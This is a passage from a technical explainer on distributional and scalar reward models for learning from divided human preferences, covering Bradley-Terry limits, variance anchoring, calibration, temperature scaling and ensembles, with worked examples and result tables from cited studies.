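The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes honestly, A comes first. If the 40% pretend to prefer B to C, B wins an average of 70% of the votes in its pairwise comparisons and A only 60%, so the minority gets its second choice instead of its last.

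### Two ways to model the distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two kinds of distributional reward model. The mean-and-variance model gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. It predicts votes by drawing a score for each response independently and comparing them:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The loss for a comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. A gap between the means therefore counts for less when either response is divisive.

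The categorical model gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores (ten in the experiments). The predicted vote share is the chance that the first response draws the higher score, plus half the chance of a tie. The loss is again the negative logarithm. Unlike a normal distribution, which has a single peak, this model can represent a response that people either love or hate. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) goes further and lets a neural network determine the shape of the distribution.

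Both kinds can do better than a Bradley-Terry reward in the 70/30 example, where each person's scores are again 1, 0 and −1.

| Model | A over B | B over C | A over C | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, best fit | 64% | 64% | 76% | 0.0036 |
| Normal distributions with the true means and variances | 67% | 67% | 73% | 0.0010 |
| Categorical distributions with the true frequencies | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

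In the last row, A draws 1 and C draws −1 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They tie with probability 0.42, and counting half of the ties as wins for A gives a prediction of 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

The spread in these models stands for disagreement, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise it with the explained variance:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

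r² lies between 0 and 1, and a low value suggests that hidden context matters. In the 70/30 example, the variance of the three means is 0.107 and the average variance within responses is 0.56, so r² is 0.16. The choice of response accounts for 16% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges account for the other 84%.

In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues made the utility of some options depend on a hidden coin toss. The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, while the distributional models assigned high variance to the options the coin affected.

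A model can detect disagreement and still fail to serve the minority. With normal distributions, a response has the higher mean exactly when the model predicts that it wins more than half the votes. A mean-and-variance model that fits the votes will therefore rank D above E in the earlier table, correcting the Borda count's choice. But it will still rank the answer about the Pell Grant below the alternative, because 80% of customers vote against it. The high variance only gives the developer a reason to look more closely, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the largest variances before deploying a system.

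### An early test with two hidden objectives

Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. In the combined data, the objective behind each choice is hidden context.

At first, a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part deliberately invited harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotator, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. They then fine-tuned several versions of a reward model from Llama-2-7B, a small open model.

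The first test of each version used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The second test measured how often, for ordinary prompts, the reward model picked the response annotators had judged more helpful.

| Training data | Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
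|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined | Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Combined | Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined | Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined | Categorical, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

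The distributional models were safer than the single score only when Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1% quantile, the score that a response exceeds 99% of the time. This ranking penalises a response that does well on one objective and badly on the other. When responses were ranked by their means, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the single score did. With 187 pairs, the fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is from 47 pairs to 25, but the mean-and-variance model improved on the single score by only nine pairs.

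Explained variance (r²) fell as expected when the helpfulness and harmlessness data were combined. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since r² was 0.53 for the first model on the combined data and for the second on the harmlessness data alone, it is useful for comparing datasets under one kind of model, but no single threshold identifies mixed objectives across models.

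This is an early result on a 2023 model, and the disagreement is between two instructions rather than two groups of people. An assistant should usually avoid an answer that is helpful but dangerous, so it makes sense to penalise answers on which the two objectives conflict. But a response that a minority needs is also divisive, and a low quantile penalises it too. In the college example, it would push the Pell Grant answer down further. In the 70/30 example, the normal distributions favour B at any quantile below about the 33rd percentile, so the 30% avoid their last choice but still don't get C.

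### Votes leave the scale of the distribution open

A variance is useful only if its size means something. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, published in May 2026, show that votes alone don't determine the means and variances of a Gaussian reward model, their name for the mean-and-variance model. Two changes leave every prediction the same:

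- Adding a constant to all the means, because only the difference between two means enters the formula.
- Multiplying all the means and all the standard deviations by the same positive number, because the number cancels in the fraction.

Means of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 with standard deviations of 0.92, 0 and 0.92 predict the same votes as means and standard deviations ten times as large. A standard deviation of 9.2 therefore doesn't indicate more disagreement than one of 0.92 unless something else fixes the scale. Bradley-Terry scores can be shifted by a constant without changing the predicted votes, but they can't be rescaled, because the Bradley-Terry rule fixes the amount of noise in advance. Rescaling doesn't change the explained variance, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

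With few responses, the votes can determine even less about each response's distribution of scores. In the 70/30 example, suppose a model gives A a mean of 0.524 and a standard deviation of 1, B a mean of 0 and almost no deviation, and C a mean of −0.00524 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The model predicts 70% on all three pairs, to within about a fifth of a percentage point, but makes A look divisive and C nearly uncontroversial. A model that reverses the roles of A and C fits equally well, although A and C are in fact equally divisive. A reward model can therefore fit the votes almost perfectly and still be wrong about which responses are divisive.

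Fang and colleagues solve the problem with a second kind of data. Fix two quality thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response's score is at least as high as each. If z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If scores are normally distributed, the probabilities of exceeding two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation. For example, if 84% of people score a response above −1 and 50% score it above 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2. If 98% score it above −1 instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 1.

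In training, each response has an anchor label that places it below the lower threshold, between the two thresholds or above the upper one. The loss adds the error on these labels, with a small weight, to the error on the soft-label votes. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and deviations converge to the true ones at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets, so extra votes can't make up for a shortage of anchor labels. In simulations with both kinds of data generated from known distributions, the anchored model recovered the true means and deviations, but the models trained only on votes did not.

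The experiments on real data depart from the theory. The proof assumes that an anchor label records whether a score drawn from the distribution of people's scores passes the threshold. Public datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues used automatic scorers to produce them, with thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. One version used Skywork, an existing reward model, and two others used the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judges. A single scorer doesn't show how people's opinions of a response vary, so the anchored deviation may partly measure how hard the scorer's label is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

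### Whether the gain comes from the variance or the extra labels

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer3, a newer human-preference dataset. They compared Bradley-Terry with hard labels, Bradley-Terry with soft labels, a plain Gaussian model and the anchored Gaussian model. They dropped the most divided pairs, those with an exactly even vote.

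The tests were RewardBench, where each pair has a designated better response, and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, followed by the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower Brier score is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The anchored column uses Skywork's labels.

| Model size, training data | Test | Bradley-Terry, hard labels | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Plain Gaussian | Anchored Gaussian |
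|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | RewardBench | 58.6%, 0.310 | 44.7%, 0.264 | 48.1%, 0.264 | 67.0%, 0.216 |
| 1B, MultiPref | PPE-P | 56.2%, 0.288 | 55.6%, 0.248 | 56.8%, 0.246 | 56.8%, 0.247 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 73.5%, 0.198 | 72.2%, 0.204 | 68.7%, 0.219 | 74.9%, 0.200 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | PPE-P | 57.4%, 0.241 | 57.3%, 0.241 | 56.3%, 0.263 | 57.4%, 0.241 |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 64.8%, 0.252 | 69.1%, 0.222 | 65.7%, 0.237 | 71.6%, 0.205 |
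| 1B, HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 59.0%, 0.291 | 59.0%, 0.276 | 58.0%, 0.275 | 60.2%, 0.254 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | RewardBench | 68.6%, 0.270 | 71.3%, 0.239 | 70.6%, 0.236 | 71.7%, 0.210 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | PPE-P | 58.5%, 0.310 | 57.5%, 0.262 | 57.8%, 0.260 | 58.8%, 0.245 |
| 8B, MultiPref | RewardBench | 69.0%, 0.244 | 72.6%, 0.203 | 78.3%, 0.178 | 82.9%, 0.151 |
| 8B, MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.9%, 0.275 | 60.4%, 0.234 | 60.9%, 0.233 | 61.3%, 0.228 |
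| 8B, HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 85.1%, 0.141 | 87.1%, 0.130 | 88.2%, 0.119 | 88.0%, 0.129 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | PPE-P | 60.0%, 0.235 | 60.4%, 0.248 | 60.4%, 0.247 | 61.5%, 0.230 |

Comparing soft-label Bradley-Terry with the plain Gaussian isolates the effect of modelling variance. In the one-billion-parameter models, modelling variance lowered accuracy on RewardBench by about a point on average and left PPE-P almost unchanged. Adding Skywork's anchors then raised accuracy by about eight points on RewardBench and one on PPE-P, so most of the benefit at this size came with the extra labels. At eight billion parameters, modelling variance alone added 5.7 points on RewardBench after training on MultiPref and 1.1 after training on HelpSteer2, but at most half a point on PPE-P. Larger models may make better use of a variance, although two training datasets are weak evidence.

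Fang and colleagues describe the plain Gaussian model and soft-label Bradley-Terry as comparable. They report that Frick's 2025 master's thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, also found Gaussian models about equal to Bradley-Terry.

The anchors may help simply because they transfer a stronger model's judgement. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE-P, better than any of the models trained with its labels. The comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same anchor labels, which would show how much of the gain requires a variance. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 8B model trained on MultiPref and anchored to DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.1% on RewardBench, higher than the judge's 81.7%. Anchoring also weakened the strong correlation between the plain model's means and deviations, so the deviation added more information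 beyond the mean.

These benchmarks say little about minorities, because neither compares predictions with the vote shares of several annotators on the same pair.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model can identify the pairs of responses that divide people, which is closer to the purpose of a variance. They found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or ambiguous prompts rather than to annotators' mistakes. Length was the most common source, contributing to 38% and 44% respectively of the disagreements they examined by hand. A model could therefore get good at detecting divided opinion by learning which responses are long, without learning anything about moral or political values.

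Their own mean-and-variance model learns from ties and from the strength of each preference as well as its direction. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten would make the model predict far fewer ties.

The table gives results on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The detection score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing gives 0.5. For a Bradley-Terry model, a smaller gap between the rewards for the two responses counted as a more divisive rating.

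| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, votes only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
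| Categorical, trained on 1–5 ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

This is the best evidence for distributional reward models in these comparisons. Small reward gaps didn't identify divisive pairs at all, even when the Bradley-Terry model was trained on every vote. Every distributional model did better than chance, but the detection scores are modest, and the models trained on richer labels scored highest.

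The third row uses the loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, and its accuracy is surprisingly poor. In their own experiment, the same kind of model was about as accurate on helpfulness as the single-score model (68.4% against 68.2%), and the plain Gaussian in the later comparison was also close to Bradley-Terry. The poor result is probably due more to that training run or dataset than to a general tendency for predicting a variance to lower accuracy.

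An ordinal reward model gives a cleaner comparison because extra labels can't explain the difference in performance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a language model that rates a response from 1 to 9, and its probabilities for the nine digits form the distribution. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one. Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss in the same 32-billion-parameter model reduced benchmark performance by 1.1% to 2.1%.

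Another experiment, on role-playing conversations, measured both effects with a smaller model. The overall score was 63.5 with Bradley-Terry, 64.3 with the ordinal loss, and 65.4 when training also used labels of good, normal or bad for each response. With additional general data, the three scores were 66.3, 68.1 and 70.2. The distribution and the quality labels each added about one or two points. The tests again measured how well the model picks better responses. The paper reports good calibration, but against labels of response quality rather than vote shares.

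Quantile reward models, such as the one Dorka proposed in 2024, describe a distribution by cut-off points, for example the scores below which 10%, 50% and 90% of it lies. Like the best categorical model above, ordinary quantile regression can't be trained on votes alone, because it needs numerical ratings.

### What separate distributions lose

Even accurate distributions for every response don't show which people like which responses. In the 70/30 example, 70% of people like A and the other 30% like C, so a chatbot that offers both gives everyone something they like. Separate distributions include the two percentages but not the fact that they describe different people. If a developer treats the two scores as independent, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of people appear to like neither response, and offering both appears to satisfy only 79%.

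This error can reverse a decision. Suppose A′ is a rewording of A that the same 70% like. If the developer treated the scores as independent, they would expect A and A′ together to satisfy 91% of people (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), more than A and C. The chatbot would then offer two versions of the majority's answer and nothing the other 30% like.

Better calibration wouldn't prevent this. The categorical distributions with the true frequencies and the ensemble of two opposed rankings both match the vote on all three pairs exactly. Yet the distributions predict that offering A and C would give 79% of people their first choice, while the ensemble predicts 100%. The ensemble is right only because its members match the people in the example. In the earlier population, which has the same vote shares but nobody who ranks the responses C, B, A, offering A and C would give only 70% their first choice.

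Treating the scores of two responses as independent can also distort the prediction for a single pair. Suppose a developer corrects a small error in A, and everyone scores the new version 0.1 higher and so prefers it. With a standard deviation of 0.92 for each version, the Gaussian formula predicts that only 53% will prefer the new one. To fit the unanimous vote, the model must either shrink the deviations, which hides the disagreement about A, or exaggerate the improvement.

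Zhang and colleagues therefore add a correlation between the two scores during training. This makes the difference between the scores of similar responses less variable, so a small improvement can win nearly every vote. They set the correlation in proportion to the share of annotators who call the pair a tie, so it can never be negative. But the scores of A and C should be negatively correlated, because the people who like one dislike the other.

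## The case for one scalar reward that predicts probabilities

A single scalar reward already implies probabilities, because the Bradley-Terry rule turns the gap between two scores into a predicted vote share. A defender of the single reward can argue that developers misuse it by training it on hard labels and ignoring the size of the gaps. On this view, developers should first train the reward on soft labels and calibrate it, and replace it only if it still predicts the votes poorly. Soft labels seem to help, since they lowered the Brier score of a Bradley-Terry model in nine of the twelve tests by Fang and colleagues.

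### How closely one set of scores can fit divided votes

In the 70/30 example, every pair has a soft label of 0.7. B lies midway between A and C by symmetry, so we can write the scores as s, 0 and −s. The gap is s for two of the pairs and 2s for A and C. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

2(σ(s) − 0.7) + 2(σ(2s) − 0.7) = 0, or σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.4.

The solution, s = 0.576, predicts probabilities of 64%, 64% and 76%. Its calibration error is about 0.0036, compared with 0.09 for a reward that only predicts which option wins.

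The remaining error comes from the way the Bradley-Terry rule combines comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that vote shares fit the rule exactly if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number such that the odds in every vote equal the ratio of the two responses' numbers. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. The 70/30 example doesn't meet this condition, because two steps at odds of 7 to 3 would require 84% of votes for A over C.

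People can disagree a lot without breaking this condition. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 84% prefer A to C. A population with all six possible rankings could produce these votes, with about 43% ranking the responses A, B, C and 3% ranking them C, B, A. A single scalar reward would match the vote shares exactly, even though 57% of the people disagree with the most common ranking on at least one pair.

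When the votes don't fit the rule, training finds the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimising the average mismatch between the actual and predicted votes, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If the data in the 70/30 example never compared A with C, the scores for A, B and C would be 0.85, 0 and −0.85. The model would be exactly right on the pairs it had seen but would predict 84% for A over C, and further tests on the same kinds of pairs wouldn't reveal the mistake.

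This constraint has few chances to cause errors in existing datasets. It matters only when the comparisons for a prompt form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. HelpSteer2 has no loops because it has only two responses per prompt, so a sufficiently flexible scalar reward could match all of its vote shares. Halpern and colleagues report about 1.8 pairs per prompt for MultiPref and 2.0 for Reddit TL;DR, so at most 38% and 52% of prompts in the two datasets, respectively, can contain a loop. PersonalLLM has about 25 pairs per prompt, but its annotators are reward models. During policy training, however, a reward model may score many responses to the same prompt, and the constraint then applies to all of them.

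A different formula can remove the error in the 70/30 example without adding a second ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a rule in which the chooser picks at random with probability α and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(r(A) − r(B)).

With α = 0.6 and very large gaps in the order A, B, C, the rule predicts 0.3 + 0.4 = 70% on every pair. One ranking and one constant therefore fit as well as the ensemble, but they imply a very different population, in which 60% of the votes are coin tosses, the rest all favour the order A, B, C, and nobody holds the opposite view.

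No rule of this kind can fit every set of votes. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a scalar reward would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, with an error of 0.028, whereas an ensemble with one model for each ranking has no error.

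A scalar reward also can't show why a vote is close. A gap near zero may mean that half of people love A and half hate it, or that everyone finds the two responses about equally good. This may partly explain why small gaps failed to identify divisive pairs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### What the single-model floor measures

Halpern and colleagues compare their ensembles with a single reward that only predicts which response in each pair wins. They ignore the size of the score gap, as they do within an ensemble, because the policy picks whichever response scores higher if the penalty for drifting from the initial model is weak. Since only the order of the scores then matters, they propose measuring the reward's regret, which is the extra disagreement with annotators that comes from siding with the minority. If annotators split 70/30 on a pair, ranking the majority's choice higher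 has a regret of 0, and ranking the other response higher has a regret of 0.4.

This is a reasonable description of a policy under a weak penalty, but it leaves out information that the reward model contains. Halpern and colleagues note that, under Bradley-Terry, the vote share shows how small the gap between two responses is, and they are surprised that developers discard this information. The policy can preserve it too. If the penalty has strength 1 and the initial model gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy chooses between them at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

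As a test of how well a model predicts vote shares, the floor is sometimes very easy to beat. Let q be the share on the majority side of a pair. Naming the winner gives a squared error of (1 − q)², and predicting 50% gives (q − 0.5)². The difference is

(1 − q)² − (q − 0.5)² = 0.75 − q.

The q² terms cancel, so the average difference depends only on the average majority share. A constant prediction of 50% beats the floor whenever that average is below 75%.

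Changing only a model's confidence, and not its predicted winners, can also reduce the error. Suppose a model names every winner correctly and always gives the winner a probability of q̄, the dataset's average majority share. Its error is the variance of the majority share q, which is exactly (1 − q̄)² below the floor. The table applies both results to the averages that Halpern and colleagues report.

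| Dataset | Average majority | Error of a constant 50%, compared with the floor | Error of naming each winner with the average share, compared with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 lower | 0.14 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 lower | 0.07 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | 0.01 higher | 0.06 lower |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | 0.09 higher | 0.03 lower |

On MultiPref, scoring up to 0.12 below the floor shows only that the ensemble's predictions aren't all 0 or 100%. On HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM, the constant and the floor are so close that rounding or a slightly different test set could reverse their order, so an ensemble that scores well below the floor must distinguish some pairs from others. Reddit TL;DR is the hardest test, because a model can score below the floor only if it predicts many of the winners and is less confident on some of the divided pairs.

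None of the four results shows that several reward functions are necessary. The last column of the table is for a predictor with one ranking and one fixed level of confidence, and its values are below the floor on every dataset. For prompts with only two responses, a scalar reward could produce the same predictions by scoring the higher-ranked response above the other by the same margin each time.

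The floor is strict in another respect, which counts in favour of the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues calculate it from the observed votes, so reaching it reliably would require knowing in advance which way each small panel voted. For a 70/30 pair with four annotators, the expected floor is about 0.10, while the best real hard judge, which always picks the population's favourite, has an expected measured error of 0.14. An ensemble that beats the floor has therefore done better than any hard judge could be expected to do in practice.

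A more direct test would compare the original predictions of each ensemble's first member with those of the full ensemble, which would show how much the additional members contribute. This would have required no extra training. The first member learned from the soft labels, so it was already a scalar reward that predicted vote shares, although the ensemble used only its ranking. Halpern and colleagues do not report this comparison.

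### Correcting the probabilities after training

A developer who already has a reward model may not need to retrain it. Temperature scaling divides every gap by one positive number, the temperature T:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T).

The developer chooses the temperature T that minimises the loss on held-out votes. A temperature above 1 moves every prediction towards 50% and leaves the ranking unchanged.

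In the 70/30 example, a reward model trained briefly on hard labels might have scores of 3, 0 and −3. It would predict 95%, 95% and 99.8%, with an error of about 0.07. The best temperature is 5.2, which shrinks the scores to 0.576, 0 and −0.576. Soft-label training would have produced the same scores, so in this example fitting a single temperature after training recovers everything the hard labels lost.

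Temperature scaling can't do this when the reward gaps don't reflect how divided people are. Suppose people split 90/10 on half of the pairs and 60/40 on the other half, but the model has learned the same gap for all of them. The best temperature then predicts 75% for every pair, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.0225. With soft-label training, the model could learn to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

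The developer also has to choose what the probabilities should match. Suppose every pair of responses splits people 70/30, and a model picks the majority's choice on 90% of pairs. The model will be 90% confident if the developer fits the temperature to majority labels, but 66% confident (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) if the developer fits it to individual votes. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of public reward models against a designated best response, which is closer to a majority label than to individual votes. A reward model that does well on their test could therefore still be overconfident about people's votes.

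*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on predicting vote shares with one model. It studies autoraters, language models that act as judges. Each autorater reads a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that people prefer the second. The test set had 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. The table shows the mean squared error against the vote shares for two small open models.

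| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original output probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised training on soft labels (5,000 prompts, ten votes each) | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes (50,000 prompts, one vote each) | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Temperature scaling alone achieved 81% of the best method's improvement for Gemma and 68% for Qwen. For Gemma, it also beat supervised training on soft labels. Retraining with reinforcement learning, however, raised the autorater's agreement with the majority from 81% to 87% for Gemma and from 74% to 86% for Qwen. Temperature scaling can't raise agreement because it doesn't change which response has the higher probability.

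The reinforcement learning method also shows why a dataset doesn't need several votes on the same pair. Let y be 1 if the annotator prefers the second response and 0 otherwise. An autorater that reports probability p that y is 1 receives the reward 1 − (p − y)². If 70% of annotators prefer the second response, reporting 70% earns 0.79 on average, reporting 100% earns 0.70 and reporting 50% earns 0.75. The autorater receives the highest average reward by reporting the true share, even though it learns only from single votes.

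Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of annotations, it is better to collect one vote on each of many prompts than ten votes on each of a few. They attribute the result to the greater variety of prompts. But the two conditions also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of reinforcement learning. The results also depended on the reward formula. A logarithmic version gave errors of 0.093 and 0.119 for the two models, both worse than temperature scaling.

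Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google language model, produced these votes while playing randomly chosen personas, and its disagreements may be easier to predict than those of real annotators. When Li and colleagues tested on human judgments, they measured only agreement with the majority of three experts, so the experiment doesn't show that autoraters can match human vote shares.

An autorater also reads both responses together, unlike a scalar reward. It can therefore predict 70% on all three pairs in the running example, which Bradley-Terry scores can't. But its answer can depend on which response comes first, while a scalar reward scores each response separately, so order doesn't affect its predictions. Before any training, Gemma's verdict was the same in both orders for 80% of pairs, and Qwen's for 65%. Reinforcement learning raised both figures to about 90%.

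### Evidence from text classification

Two studies of text classifiers provide conflicting evidence on whether one calibrated model is enough. Neither involves reward models, but both compare predictions with the judgments of several annotators.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) supports the single model. The researchers studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The researchers trained otherwise identical classifiers on either the majority grade or the full distribution of grades, then calibrated the majority-trained one. Calibration achieved most of the improvement in matching the annotators, and training on the distribution added a little more. The same pattern appeared in datasets on abuse and irony. Classifiers with similar accuracy on majority labels could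 still differ greatly in how well they matched the distribution, so a developer can't choose between them by accuracy alone.

The irony dataset recorded the annotators' gender. A model that predicted the distribution of labels matched both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels did, but the gap in performance between the two groups stayed the same. If 70% of women and 50% of men find a comment ironic, a single predicted probability can't be right for both groups. Better calibration can therefore improve predictions for a minority without narrowing the gap between it and the majority.

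*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) reports a large advantage for ensembles. Its method combines up to ten classifiers and learns how many to use and how to weight them. By default, the classifiers learn from one randomly chosen annotator's label for each text. On four datasets about misogyny, abuse, hate speech and offensive language, the ensemble's cross-entropy was 40% to 78% lower than that of the comparison models, which included single models trained on soft labels. Cross-entropy is the average of −log of the probability that a model gives to each annotator's label.

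Correcting overconfidence could produce a reduction of this size without representing several viewpoints. If a model predicts 99% when the true share is 70%, its cross-entropy is 1.39. Lowering the prediction to 70% reduces this to 0.61, a fall of 56%. Temperature scaling could make that change in a single model, and averaging several classifiers can also reduce overconfidence. A fair test would compare the ensemble with a single soft-label model after temperature scaling, but the paper's summary of results doesn't include this comparison.

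The ensemble's treatment of disagreement is another reason for caution. Cui and colleagues add a loss term that either encourages or discourages differences between the classifiers, and they choose whichever option performs better on validation data. The better ensemble may therefore be the one whose members agree more. The ensemble also averages its members' probabilities into one distribution for each text, whereas each member of a pairwise calibrated ensemble keeps its own ranking.

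Both studies used ConvAbuse, a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, but one predicted five levels of severity and the other only whether a message was offensive. They also used different classifiers and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither study can show how much the Bradley-Terry rule limits a model's predictions, because a classifier gives each text its own distribution of labels, and its predictions for different texts don't have to add up along a common scale.

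### When several orderings predict better than one

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is a fairer comparison for the single reward than the hard-judge floor, because the mixture can also predict probabilities. Chawla and colleagues made this comparison on choices by seven open language models. Each model chose between pairs of items in four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They asked each question in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples.

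They first tested whether any single set of scores could explain the choices if the chooser added independent random noise to each score. This requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The 70/30 example just satisfies this condition because its three shares are equal. The language models often violated it. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained statistically significant when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately.

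Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures in which each component has its own scores and rate of random choice. They report that these mixtures predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model. But the number of components varied widely, and in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, a single component carried practically all the weight. So a single set of scores can fail a strict statistical test and still be the best summary that fitting a mixture produces.

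Several components don't necessarily represent several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted components for city populations, which have correct answers, so the extra components probably describe patterns of error. In simulations, the method also became less reliable when the true number of components reached five.

The study includes one set of human choices, from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. The mixture used the equivalent of 2.6 components for these choices, which suggests that a single ordering oversimplifies people's votes on moral dilemmas. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary preference data, where much of the disagreement is about the length or style of a response.

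### Whether one reward makes better use of the data

A single reward requires estimating fewer quantities, so it may predict better when votes are scarce. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but nine score gaps determine all the Bradley-Terry predictions. Votes comparing A with C and C with B also help estimate the gap between A and B. If all pairs receive the same number of votes and the splits are roughly even, fitting scores to m responses reduces the variance of an estimated gap to 2/m of what the direct votes alone would give. For ten responses, this is like having five times as many votes on each pair.

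The benefit can outweigh the error from a wrong model. In the 70/30 example, suppose n people vote on each pair. Using the raw vote shares as predictions gives an expected error of 0.21/n, while the Bradley-Terry fit gives about 0.0036 + 0.14/n. Up to about 19 votes per pair, the fit is closer to the population's true shares, even though it can never match them exactly. With ten votes, the error is about 0.018 for the Bradley-Terry fit and 0.021 for the raw shares. Human preference datasets usually have far fewer votes per pair than this.

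An ensemble needs more data than the Bradley-Terry model mainly because the developer has to discover the rankings as well as their weights. If the developer already knew that the population held only the two opposed rankings, the only unknown would be the minority's weight, and the expected error would be 0.07/n, lower than the Bradley-Terry model's for any number of votes.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, scores are easier to learn when the comparisons connect the responses well and when the margins between preferred and rejected responses are large. Pooling votes from different people helps with the first condition, because it can link responses that no single person compared. The second condition is a problem for a reward meant to represent disagreement, because closely divided pairs have small margins.

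Pooling data is a stronger argument against training a separate reward for each group than against the ensembles of Halpern and colleagues, because every member of those ensembles learns from the whole dataset. Very small groups provide little data, so a pooled reward scores responses for them mostly from other people's votes. This helps when a group's preferences differ only slightly from everyone else's, but hurts when they are the opposite.

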